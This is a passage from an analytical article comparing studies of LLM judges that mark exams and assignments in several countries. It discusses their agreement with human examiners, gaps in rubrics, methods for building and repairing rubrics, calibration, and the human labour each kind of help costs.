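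| Author of the answer | Committee's total (out of 100) | GPT-4o's total | Committee, legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark is 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three answers that the committee failed. The committee gave no points for legal provisions because the answers cited irrelevant or non-existent law, or just repeated provisions from the exam paper. GPT-4o gave nearly full marks for them, even though its criterion, whether the answer used "existing, necessary and applicable laws", seems clear enough. A candidate also fails for any fundamental error, regardless of the answer's score, and none of GPT-4o's eight criteria covered that rule.

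Three answers to one question are too few to show how often this happens. Language models also wrote all three fluently, and Karp and colleagues say the committee itself found them convincing at first glance. Scripts by human candidates might be easier to mark because weak legal reasoning would more often come with weak writing. But this is a serious failure for anyone who wants to use an LLM judge to find out whether a model could pass a professional exam.

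### Why do the results differ so much?

The studies differ in almost everything that could matter.

| Study | Judge | Language and task | Sample | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 | English; short answers, maths and essays | 32,534 answers | Two examiners for each answer |
| Karjus and colleagues | Five models from 2024–25 | Estonian; essays of about 200 or 400 words | 1,545 essays | Two examiners for each essay |
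| Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra | GPT-4o, from 2024 | Finnish; one factual question | 1,016 answers | Final official mark |
| Kubesch and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024 | German; two longer texts | 101 exams | One grader |
| Karp and colleagues | GPT-4o, from 2024 | Polish; a legal decision | Three answers, all by models | Committee's mark |

Part of the gap between Finland's 75% and Austria's 32.8% arises because the Finnish figure allows an error of two points, while the Austrian one requires an exact match. Finland's exact-match rate is 22.7%, lower than Austria's, although an exact match is harder with 16 possible marks than with five grades.

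The weaker models and poor scans seem more likely than language to explain why the German essays had the worst results of the three. Far more German text is available for training models than Estonian or Finnish text.

The criteria may help explain the contrast between Finland and Poland, which can't come from model age because both studies used GPT-4o. Finland's guidelines set out the points for each type of rainfall and list the relevant words, so the judge mostly had to check whether the facts were there. In Poland, the judge had to decide whether a legal argument worked, and the criteria didn't specify what would earn 10 points instead of 28. GPT-4o may have given points for legal citations without checking whether they fitted the case. It made a similar but milder mistake in Finland, where it missed incorrectly used keywords in 1.8% of the answers.

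Researchers would need to vary one thing at a time to separate these explanations. An easy first step would be to have a current model mark the Polish answers with the same criteria. If it also gave them 85 points, the problem would lie in the criteria or the task, not just in an old model.

### The same judges at three universities

Corsi and colleagues came closer to this kind of test. They kept the language, subject and models the same and changed the university. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate prompt for each model, and tested it on the remaining 608. The table gives the QWK with the universities' marks.

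| Judge | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.282 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Average of the three | 0.616 | 0.415 | 0.345 |

GPT-5.4 was the best single judge at Cambridge and the worst at the other two universities, so testing the models only at Cambridge would have led to the wrong choice for the other two. The mix of grades explains little of this. The average error at Manchester Metropolitan was 3.1 marks higher than at Cambridge, and it would still have been 2.7 marks higher if Manchester Metropolitan had awarded the same mix of grades as Cambridge.

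The universities' criteria didn't help. Adding the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks and made almost no difference to the other two models. Claude and Gemini did best with no rubric, and GPT-5.4 did best with only a short summary of the grade boundaries. Most of the figures in the table therefore come from judges that weren't given the official criteria. This fits the earlier evidence that general descriptors add little for a recent model, though university criteria for a whole degree are much less specific than an exam board's mark scheme for one question.

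All three models bunched their marks towards the middle. When human markers put two assignments ten marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. First-class assignments got about 12 marks too few, and those below 50 got about 12 too many. Some of this would happen with a second human marker too, because an unusually high or low mark is often partly luck. If two people's marks are equally spread and correlate at 0.6, assignments that one person puts ten marks apart will be six marks apart on average in the other's marking. But even the lowest correlation for a compulsory unit in the 1997 study, 0.47, would give a gap of 4.7 marks, so the models bunched their marks more than we'd expect from a human.

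This bunching was hard to undo, and explicitly telling the models to avoid it improved none of them. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks corrected its overall severity and cut its average error from 7.39 to 6.71. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised Claude's QWK further, from 0.459 to 0.491, but increased the error to 7.58, because stretching magnifies mistakes along with real differences.

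Using a panel of models didn't solve the problem either. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the models' errors were unrelated. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. They also gave higher marks for more complex sentences, although sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with the human marks. Agreement among several LLM judges is therefore poor evidence that they have marked an assignment correctly.

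Agreement figures are higher for GCSE essays than for university ones, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. Fox and colleagues deliberately sampled GCSE answers from across the full range of attainment, which raises QWK, and calculated it separately for each question. Corsi and colleagues combined 87 different university assignments, and the Cambridge marks were mostly in the 60s. Each university essay also had only one final mark, so there was no way to check how closely a second marker at the same university would have matched it.

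### When the official criteria don't settle the mark

Average agreement can also hide a disagreement about what the criteria mean, as in the mock Thai bar exam by Akarajaradwong and colleagues. Three examiners and 26 models, including the three judges mentioned earlier, marked the same 15 answers. Each grader had the question, the model answer and the official grading regulation.

On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with each other as closely as three leading models did. Both groups scored 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, the scale used earlier for this exam. On the remaining question, the models scored 0.68 and the examiners scored −0.34, which means less agreement than expected by chance.

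The cause was a gap in the regulation. Three answers to that question correctly concluded that a supplier could claim payment for some refrigerators, but they didn't cite the section of the code with the decisive rule about good faith. For an answer with the right conclusion, the regulation allows 0–1 points if the reasoning is unusable, 5–6 if it is acceptable and 7–8 if it is good. It doesn't specify which of these applies when an answer doesn't cite the decisive section. Examiner A treated the omission as nearly fatal, while B and C treated it as a minor fault.

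| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiners' average | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All the judges in the table named the missing section in their explanations, but they treated the omission as less serious than A did. None of the 26 models consistently marked these answers as A did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 22 of them as agreeing with B and C, using a cut-off of an average of 5 or more on the three answers. By my count from their published averages, 16 models fell within B and C's actual range of 6 to 8. Some of the others, like Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged slightly less, which is arguably a compromise between the two readings. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with marks of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, but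 it agreed poorly with A on the exam as a whole.

If a company chooses its judge by comparing each model with the examiners' average, Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more accurate on these three answers than any of the examiners. Its mean error is 0.8 points, while the examiners' distances from the average are 1.6 for B, 2.1 for C and 3.7 for A. But the average is close to 5, a mark that none of the examiners thought was right.

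Suppose one judge gave A's marks on these three answers, another gave B's, and both matched the examiners' average perfectly on the other 12. The mean error over the whole exam would be 0.74 points for the first judge and 0.32 for the second. Their marks for the first answer would differ by six points out of ten. The company would choose the second judge for its smaller error. It might never notice that it had also settled a legal question, because an average over all 15 answers doesn't show that the error comes from how the judge reads the law.

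B and C may well be right, but they are only two people, and the researchers deliberately didn't let the examiners discuss their standards first. In a real exam with standardisation, a senior examiner would probably have ruled on the missing section and could have agreed with A. If so, nearly every model in the study would have marked these answers far too generously, and choosing a different model would have made little difference. Fifteen answers and one gap in one regulation are too few to show how common such cases are, or whether models usually agree with the majority.

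### What do official criteria secure by themselves?

Most of these studies can't show how much the official criteria helped, because they gave the criteria to every judge. GPT-5.5 might have agreed almost as well with the GCSE examiners if it had used a tutor's rubric, or none. Corsi and colleagues also tested judges without a rubric, and those judges did no worse.

LLM judges seem to match examiners best when the official criteria specify the content that earns marks. On the two Thai questions where the regulation and model answer determined the correct answer, examiners and models agreed well without any meeting or practice scripts. The GCSE judges also did well with only a mark scheme. For questions like these, someone with the official documents and a recent model can probably get marks about as consistent as a second examiner's.

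Official criteria don't ensure that an LLM judge grades with the right severity, as the Estonian results show, or that it uses the full scale. They also can't resolve points they don't cover, and they don't guarantee that a judge will notice an irrelevant or invented citation. Each of these problems calls for a different check.

A sample of scripts that examiners have already marked can show whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient, but the sample may need to be fairly large. At Manchester Metropolitan, Claude's errors had a standard deviation of about 10 marks after allowing for its average bias. With that spread, 100 marked assignments would be enough to estimate the bias to within about two marks either way. The sample should include many very good and very weak scripts, because a judge that bunches its marks can look accurate on typical ones.

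Scripts on which examiners disagree sharply are more useful for finding gaps in the criteria than a larger random sample, which may contain few of the answers that expose them. Each examiner can explain what they think the criteria require, and someone with the authority to set the standard can then decide.

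## Can a good rubric be built or repaired from public material?

A practice question that never appeared in a real exam has no official mark scheme, so anyone who wants an LLM judge to mark answers to it has to build a rubric from the syllabus, glossary and band descriptors that the exam board publishes. At least one study platform already does this.

### From a syllabus to a mark

Xu and colleagues built their system with Studitory, a platform whose 5,700 registered students are preparing for the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving qualification in New South Wales. For each new question, the system works through six steps:

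1. It finds the parts of the syllabus that the question covers. The syllabus lists concepts that students "learn about" and skills that they "learn to" use, and software ranks both by how close they are in meaning to the question. The system keeps one skill for a question worth up to 5 marks and as many as four for one worth 16 to 20, a rule based on seven years of past papers.
2. It checks that the chosen concepts and skills cover the syllabus outcomes the question should test, and re-ranks or discards sets that don't.
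3. It looks up the question's main verb in the official glossary. "Explain", for example, requires a link between cause and effect.
4. A language model groups the results into criteria that state what evidence a marker should look for.
5. The model turns the criteria into mark ranges, using the style of the official band descriptors. It writes fewer levels for short questions and more for those worth 15 marks or more.
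6. A model marks the answer against each criterion and gives reasons for the mark.

The prompts also include 13 official principles for writing marking guidelines, such as allowing for other correct approaches.

One five-mark economics question was about how other countries' protectionism affects Australia's current account. The system's rubric gives 4–5 marks for at least one well-explained link, such as from a foreign tariff on iron ore to lower export income. It gives 2–3 marks for an underdeveloped link and 1 mark for vague statements about less trade. This is much more specific than a general band descriptor. However, the rubric draws on no student scripts, so the judge still has to decide how much explanation makes a link well explained rather than underdeveloped.

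### One tutor and 37 answers

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 47 questions that a single tutor had marked under time pressure, with a few errors. They set aside ten as a pool of examples and used the other 37 for the test. The alternative was a single prompt that gave GPT-5 the syllabus, the band descriptors, the verbs and five of the tutor's marked answers. This simple prompt matched the tutor's marks better than the six-step pipeline did, with a concordance coefficient of 0.81 and a weighted kappa of 0.64. (The two figures differ, so this kappa presumably doesn't use quadratic weights and isn't comparable with the QWKs in earlier sections.)

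The simple prompt included five answers marked by the same tutor whose marks it had to predict, while the pipeline as described uses no marked answers. Those five examples may have been enough to convey how severe the tutor was, as the exemplars did for the physics essays. The result therefore doesn't show that building a rubric is wasted effort. A fairer test would give both methods the same five answers.

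The sample is also too small to measure agreement precisely. If we treat the 0.81 as an ordinary correlation, 37 answers give a 95% interval from about 0.66 to 0.90. If the questions had different maximum marks, some of the agreement came from that, since a good answer to a five-mark question gets more marks than a good answer to a two-mark one, whoever marks it. With only one tutor, we can't distinguish good marking from a good imitation of that tutor.

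The pipeline did better on its justifications. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 compared them with the tutor's and rated the pipeline's better in 26 of 37 cases, with 11 ties. Against the simple prompt, the pipeline had 19 wins, 17 ties and one loss. But the models judged by criteria drawn from the official marking principles, which the pipeline's prompts already contained, and no student or examiner rated the justifications.

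A justification can be clear and traceable to a rule but still wrong. One four-mark question asked students to "discuss" the consequences of a growing current account deficit. The official glossary lets students give points for and/or against, but someone had set the pipeline to require both. A student who wrote only about the harmful consequences got 4 marks from the tutor and 1 from the pipeline, whose justification was that the answer hadn't covered both sides. The stricter rule would affect every "discuss" question on the platform. Xu and colleagues add that teachers disagree about whether the verb requires both sides.

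In about five weeks of early use, people overrode 92 of the platform's 3,166 marks (2.9%). This rate doesn't establish how accurate the marks are, because a student who accepts a mark may not know that it's wrong.

### Splitting an official answer into items

Some exam bodies publish the answers they expect but not the points for each part. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses such answers from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities, UNICAMP and USP. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model, split the official answer to each of 919 subquestions into equally weighted yes/no criteria. An answer that meets *m* of *k* criteria scores 10 × *m*/*k*.

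One subquestion is about the role of ATP in muscle contraction. The official answer is that ATP supplies the energy to detach the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. The model split this into three equally weighted criteria: ATP supplies energy, the cross-bridges detach, and the answer names both proteins. A student who leaves out only the detachment gets 6.67 out of 10, the same as one who leaves out only the protein names, although an examiner might consider the detachment the whole point of the question. The official answer doesn't include weights, so the equal split is a guess. The Brazilian bar exam, by contrast, has a published table that lists the points for each part.

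To check the judge, which was also Sabiá-4, two people applied the generated criteria to answers by five models. Their kappa with each other was 0.82, and the judge's kappas with them were 0.69 and 0.64. Most of the judge's errors gave too much credit. Because the people used the same generated criteria, their agreement with the judge shows that it can apply those criteria fairly well, but not that the resulting scores match those of the universities' examiners.

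An expected answer also doesn't list what earns no points. Evan Chen, who has written rubrics for a mathematics olympiad, recommends three lists for marking a proof: steps that earn points, observations that earn none, and errors that lose points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used this advice to prompt models to write marking schemes, with Chen's rubrics as examples because other competitions don't publish theirs. This is the best kind of informal guidance because it comes from experience and concerns the structure of a scheme, which carries over to new questions more easily than content does.

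### Why choosing criteria is harder than listing them

Models can usually generate most of the relevant criteria if they have the right documents. *The Coverage Selection Gap* tested this on legal and financial checks of companies and suppliers, using rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria written by senior practitioners. A model searched the documents in several ways, such as going through contract terms one by one or following a named company from file to file. This produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria for each of four test tasks, covering 87.6% of the practitioners' criteria on average. During development, each new way of searching raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same way raised it by at most 1.5.

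A usable rubric has to be much shorter than the full pool of criteria. When software ranked the pool without access to the practitioners' rubrics, its top 60 criteria covered only 34.9% of theirs. A selector with access to those rubrics needed just 60 criteria to match the whole pool's coverage of 87.6%. The difference of 52.7 percentage points is the "gap" in the paper's title.

Some of that gap comes from a weak ranking method. It favored criteria that resembled others in the pool, so it tended to repeat the same requirement in different words and miss rare ones. A better method would probably narrow the gap, although having a language model prune the list made the overall results worse. Even a better method could not match a selector that has the answers. A model decided which criteria matched, and no human checked its decisions.

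The problem is still likely to arise in exams, where a six-mark question has room for only a few criteria. A model could list forty sensible things to look for in the railways essay, and the specialist's points might well be among them, along with dates, spelling and a formal conclusion. If all forty counted equally, the quality of the judgement would hardly affect the mark. Mark schemes for past questions can help someone choose the criteria, because they show the kinds of points the board has credited before.

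### Can judges repair a rubric by themselves?

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous, and someone could rewrite it without paying for human marks. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three companies. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into clauses, and the judges applied every clause to practice items. The editor then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most, up to half of the total. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

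On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, editing the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with one another by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). The rise was 0.074 relative to the control, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. The judges' rank correlation with the experts did not detectably change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other benchmarks, HealthBench and a set of chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' own standard for an effect. On all three, agreement with people was slightly lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing the control clauses, though chance could explain this.

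The likely reason is that the editor doesn't know which reading the human raters had in mind. In the mock Thai bar exam, an editor could have added either Examiner A's strict view of the missing legal section or B and C's lenient view to the rubric, and the judges would have agreed more closely with each other either way. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then settling them with a few human labels or the original instructions to raters. A platform could have found its problem with "discuss" this way, but a teacher would still have had to decide what the word meant.

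Some faults have an obvious repair. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer doesn't ask the user for more information. In a trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer had asked follow-up questions and so should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Rewording the criterion to avoid the double negative might help. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes similar repairs made by hand. The descriptions of adjacent marks in its first mark scheme overlapped, so the researchers made them mutually exclusive, then cut each one to a single strength and a single limitation. This last change improved GPT-4o's grading.

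### Repairs that use marked answers

A model can use human marks to correct its rubric. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, used 200 marked essays for each test. A model marked ten essays, compared its scores with the human ones, and rewrote the rubric. It kept the new version only if agreement with the human scores, measured by QWK, improved on a separate set of 100 essays. It repeated this process ten times.

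| Starting rubric | ASAP, before → after | TOEFL, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Official rubric | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Simplified official rubric | 0.33 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| One line giving only the scale | 0.17 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.64 |

After revision, the one-line rubric did slightly better than the revised official one. The official rubric still contributed to this result, because the people who marked the ASAP essays had used it, and the revised one-line rubric reflects its standard through their marks. Revision helped four of five models on ASAP but only two on TOEFL. Some of the gain may have come from a change in scoring severity rather than from better criteria.

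Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combined several repairs in a system called RULERS. First, a model converts the rubric into a fixed checklist of 20 items, grouped by quality, which the judge then uses unchanged for every text. The judge scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and has to support its scores with quotations that software can check against the text. For a quality with *n* items and scores *d*, the system calculates

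share = Σ*d* ÷ (2 × *n*).

Five items with scores of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 add up to 6 out of 10, which becomes 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Finally, the system learns from 200 human-scored texts how to combine these results into one score and fit it to the human scale.

Hong and colleagues also calibrated the scores from an ordinary prompt on the same 200 texts, to see how much of the improvement came from calibration alone. The table gives the QWKs for GPT-4o-mini.

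| Texts | Ordinary prompt | Ordinary prompt, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, school essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| DREsS, essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| SummHF, summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| WebNLG, text written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

RULERS gained much more on the essays than calibration alone can explain, but it isn't clear that the fixed checklist and the quotations caused the gain. It may also come from giving the calibration step a score for each quality, which it can weight to match the human marks, whereas an ordinary prompt gives it only one number per essay. Removing the fixed checklist lowered QWK on ASAP 2.0 by 0.03 and removing the quotations lowered it by 0.02, but the standard errors of those results were larger than either drop.

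The quotation check is also narrow. In the Polish legal exam, it would have confirmed that the answers cited legal provisions, but not that the provisions existed or applied to the case. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that conversion does not fix a vague or incomplete rubric.

A judge can also learn from an expert's reasons. For *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, a model drafted each rubric from an expert's reference answer. Experts rewrote the draft and set the weights, a second expert reviewed it, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. For some tasks, experts then marked one GPT-5 answer against every criterion and explained each verdict. The judge received this marked answer before scoring other models' answers.

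The judge's rate of agreement with experts was 52 percentage points higher than its rate of disagreement, which means 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if there were no ties. Liu and colleagues report that this was much better than a judge without the example. One marked answer can show how an expert reads each criterion, which five marks alone can't, but it gives little information about how severely to mark a much weaker answer.

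### What calibration can and can't correct

Calibration changes a judge's marks after the judge has given them. A common method is to match percentiles. If *F*ⱼ(*x*) is the share of marked scripts to which the judge gives *x* or less, and *F*ₕ is the same for the examiners, then

calibrated mark = *F*ₕ⁻¹(*F*ⱼ(*x*)).

Suppose a judge marking the railways question gives 2 to the weakest fifth of scripts, 3 to the middle three-fifths and 4 to the best fifth. The examiners give 1 to a fifth of the scripts, 3 to three-fifths and 5 to a fifth. Calibration changes the judge's 2s to 1s and its 4s to 5s and leaves its 3s alone, so its marks have the same spread as the examiners'.

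Now suppose that the rubric doesn't credit students who argue that the towns grew first. The judge gives 3 to one such essay that deserves 5, and also to an ordinary essay that deserves 3. Calibration gives both 3. A formula that uses only the judge's mark can't separate two essays with the same mark. If it also never moves a higher mark below a lower one, it can't reverse a pair that the judge ranked in the wrong order.

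Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, found the same pattern in 62,621 judgments on five datasets. Matching percentiles cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, but left the median rank correlation with human scores at 0.494. Matching the spread of human scores doesn't always reduce the error, though, as the attempt to stretch Claude's marks for university psychology assignments showed.

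A judge may be as strict as human raters on average and still predict their ratings of individual answers poorly. Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from their own occupations in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*. The workers rated 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the share rated acceptable by the judges ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Calibration removed nearly all the average bias, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings (a correlation of about 0.29). Only one worker rated each answer, so some of the unexplained variation is probably noise in the human ratings.

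Weights are an intermediate case. If the judge reports a separate score for each criterion, a regression on human marks can learn to weight the quality of the judgement more heavily than the dates, as RULERS can. The regression can't add a criterion that the judge never scored.

| Fault | Example from the railways question | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong severity | Every essay gets one mark too few | Calibration on a sample of marked scripts |
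| Bunched marks | Nearly every essay gets 3 | Matching percentiles, at the risk of magnifying errors |
| Wrong weights | Three dates count as much as the judgement | Regression on separate scores, or an examiner's decision |
| Ambiguous wording | Judges disagree about what counts as "sustained" | An examiner's ruling, or marked scripts near the boundary |
| Missing criterion | No credit for arguing that towns grew first | Someone who adds the criterion |

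### What does each kind of help cost?

Han and Kim's 129,770 requests cost $236.69, or about 0.2 cents each, so computing is cheap and nearly all the cost is people's time. None of these studies compares the hours directly, but an invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a specialist needs three hours to write a rubric for the railways question, or one hour to review a model's draft, and an examiner needs four minutes to mark a script. Suppose also that the judge's errors, apart from its average bias, have a standard deviation of one mark out of six.

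| Help | Time | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist writes the rubric | 3 hours | Content, weights and the unusual answers the specialist foresees |
| Specialist reviews a model's draft | 1 hour | Corrections to what is there, and some of what is missing |
| Examiner marks 20 scripts | 1 hour 20 minutes | The judge's average bias to within about 0.4 marks |
| Examiner marks 100 scripts | 6 hours 40 minutes | The judge's average bias to within about 0.2 marks |

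A specialist's review looks like the best value, but the specialist may not notice what the draft leaves out. Listing the main points before reading the draft could reduce this risk.

It can take many marked scripts to find a rare problem. If 3% of students argue that towns grew first, a random sample of 20 scripts has a 54% chance of containing no such essay, and a sample of 100 has a 5% chance. Even when the sample contains one, the examiner's mark only shows that something went wrong, and a person still has to work out what. A specialist who knows the history might think of this argument without reading any scripts.

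A few hundred scripts are usually plenty for correcting severity. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 100 or 200 labelled examples worked better than more elaborate stopping rules, and that ten times as much data reduced the error by only 4.3%. Hong and colleagues' system reached a QWK of 0.693 on ASAP 2.0 with 50 marked essays and 0.708 with 200. It needed more examples on the summaries, where with 50 it did worse than an ordinary prompt calibrated on the same number.

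But these numbers are for one task, and an exam has many. In Subasic and colleagues' study, every calibration method struggled on the one dataset that had a different rubric for each item. A correction learned on one question may not suit the next, so an exam with ten questions might need ten samples. Workload was a limit in *Xpertbench*, where experts revised the rubrics for all 1,346 tasks, but examples were marked and checked for only 245.

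The number of answers to be marked matters too. Spending nearly seven hours on 100 scripts makes sense if 10,000 students will answer the question, but if only 150 will, the examiner might as well mark the other 50. A developer who only wants to know what share of a model's answers would pass can use human labels either to correct the judge's pass rate or to estimate the true rate directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares the two methods. Suppose a judge passes 70% of answers, and the labels show that it passes 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. The true rate *t* then satisfies 0.9*t* + 0.4(1 − *t*) = 0.7, so *t* is 60%. Correcting the judge's rate can be more precise than using the labels alone if the judge is accurate and marks many more answers than people could. But with the judges and numbers of labels that Lyu and Thompson studied, combining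 labels with the judge's verdicts gave small gains in precision at most. Correcting the overall rate also doesn't identify which answers the judge passed by mistake, so it can't correct an individual student's mark.

Exam boards already produce marked scripts with explanations for standardisation, so sharing a set with a tutoring company would take little extra marking time. But they would need to protect students' privacy and keep back any scripts they still use to test examiners.
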